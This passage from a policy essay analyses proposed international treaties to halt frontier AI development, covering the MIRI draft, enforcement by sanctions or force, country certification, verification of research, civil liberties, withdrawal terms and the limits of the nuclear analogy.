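Paying researchers to stay looks more practical. MIRI proposes funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, which is small beside the hundreds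 of billions that Meta's chief executive has committed to AI infrastructure. Some of the 150 would want far more than $1 million, and those who believe in the work might refuse any offer.

### Action against projects outside the agreement

MIRI's *Summary* explains that members would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those who did. These measures would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or attack its data centre.

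These powers extend to any "State or other actor", whether or not it has joined. A licence from its host state would not exempt a developer, though it would under a halt copied from Resolution 1540. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The treaty could therefore permit a missile strike on a company's data centre without giving the company any duties of its own or any chance to argue that its model was harmless.

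The legal objection is serious, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Scher and colleagues reply that states act against such threats anyway. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without a treaty authorizing it. The draft would at least make force a last resort, require a public statement of its purpose and the conditions for ending it, and forbid annexation.

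Written limits are better than none, but the proposed review of each attack is weak. The Executive Council would judge whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block any finding against itself. Threatening force is also unlikely to work against a friendly democracy, since nobody would expect Washington to bomb a data centre in Vienna. Members would have to rely on withholding chips and trade from such a country. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members and offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters.

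### Certifying countries

A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, relies on trade alone for enforcement. An international organisation would certify that a country's regulation of AI met agreed standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips from them. Its models include the bodies that set standards for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which presses countries with weak money-laundering controls to improve them.

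The organisation would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its export markets just as a careless one would. So would a developer that moved to an uncertified country, even if it broke no local law. Companies would have no standing before the organisation, but they would have a strong commercial reason to press their own governments to qualify. That is an advantage over the MIRI draft, under which MIRI expects companies outside the coalition to lobby against joining.

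The trade ban would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing abroad, and customs officers would struggle to tell which goods AI had helped to make. The ban also depends on the host state valuing trade with certified countries more than it values the developer. Trager and colleagues designed their scheme to enforce minimum standards, so certified countries would have to agree on a training ceiling before the scheme could support a halt.

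Under "Chips for Peace", a similar plan by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, member countries would regulate AI nationally, share its benefits, and withhold inputs from countries that stay out. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that such clubs of advanced states risk widening global inequality, a complaint that poorer countries already make about nuclear rules.

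Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recommend a stricter rule modeled on the Outer Space Treaty, which holds states responsible for their commercial operators. Under such a rule, Austria would be responsible for a model trained by a developer in Vienna as if the government had trained it. The rule would not help against a host country that refused to accept it.

### Checking what researchers do

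A ceiling on compute would gradually lose its effect if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 ceiling would match a present-day run of 10^26 after a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, by one estimate. The draft therefore bans work on better general training methods and on more efficient AI chips.

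*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would count as high-risk organisations, which would probably have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. They might host full-time auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has since 1978. AI systems could screen their code for forbidden experiments, and inspectors could oversee monitoring software on employees' computers. Several employees from different divisions might have to sign regular statements that no banned research was under way. These are the most direct duties that any of the proposals would place on a company.

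Such checks work much better on a known company that cooperates than on a few researchers working in secret. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, and he knows of no method that could find all research done on that scale. Researchers would need more chips to learn whether an idea worked at scale, which would make them easier to notice. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

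AI systems that do research themselves make the problem worse. The MIRI draft assumes that existing models, as of August 2025, cannot do much to advance AI. In 2026 Scher reported that frontier developers were working to automate the jobs of their engineers and researchers, though people remained important. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that this would be more invasive. A company that had such a model before a halt could move abroad with the weights and enough chips to run it, and would hardly need to recruit anyone. The draft's rules on training and staff would then matter less than its controls on chips.

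Keeping methods secret would delay their spread, but probably not for long. Hatz reviews a study of the Manhattan Project, which concludes from the success of Soviet spies that key AI ideas would leak even under wartime security. The commentary on the draft treats American encryption controls, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent for containing research, but those controls largely failed.

### Civil liberties

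Under the draft, officials of two rival powers would question scientists, track their careers and be present in their workplaces. The draft would also bar some people from publishing or teaching what they know. In the United States, the closest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that rule can constitutionally bind private citizens. The government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could decide it.

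Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the system, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already carry out extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, shared control and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

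This argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is close, and existing surveillance is a poor reason to add more. Scher answers the objection better by distinguishing between methods. Whistleblower channels intrude very little and are among the most useful, while other checks could enable political repression or suppress legitimate research if governments introduced them without safeguards. Automated screening could reduce the intrusion by passing only suspected violations to a human inspector. A government that wanted to reassure its researchers could start with the least intrusive checks, but it would be less certain of detecting hidden work.

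### Leaving the treaty

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but would have to spend that year handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A state that left to shelter a developer would therefore have to give up the chips the developer needed. If it kept them, the remaining members would have to decide whether to use sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

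Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much looser treaty. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

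Companies have no formal role in this arrangement, but Finke expects them to influence it. They would have a financial reason to meet, on paper, the conditions for lifting the limits, whether or not the risks had fallen. If they expected the treaty to expire, they could spend its last years preparing to train at full speed. He also invites them to turn their own rules for releasing models into conditions that governments could use.

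A developer would have less need to move abroad under a fixed term than under an indefinite halt, because investors might wait five years. But it would have strong reason to keep its researchers together and buy as many chips as the rules allowed, and if the treaty lapsed, the race would resume with larger clusters. The longer notice period in the MIRI draft, together with the surrender of chips, is a better defence against a government that withdraws to help a company, though governments are more likely to sign a treaty with the shorter term.

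### How far the nuclear comparison helps

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear agreements, and critics doubt that this works. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One difference listed in those studies is that private industry leads AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Other differences in the studies Hatz reviewed are that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger.

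AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. The article instead favors standard-setting bodies, such as the one for civil aviation. Such standards would do little about models that a developer never sells.

Scher and colleagues answer that past treaties show their measures are feasible, but don't guarantee that they would succeed. Hatz argues more broadly that nuclear history can be useful even where it does not resemble AI, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows what fails, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. France or India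 might see the MIRI draft in the same way, since it gives the United States and China a veto and denies chips to countries that stay out.

Hatz is right that we can learn from the differences in a comparison, but the proposals have a gap because private companies play a different role in AI than in nuclear technology. The nuclear treaties restrained an industry that governments had created or licensed, so they offer no example of governments stopping the main work of rich companies that had grown up independently of government. The ozone treaty is a closer precedent because it made chemical companies give up a profitable product. But those companies could sell substitutes, while a developer under a halt would have only its older models.
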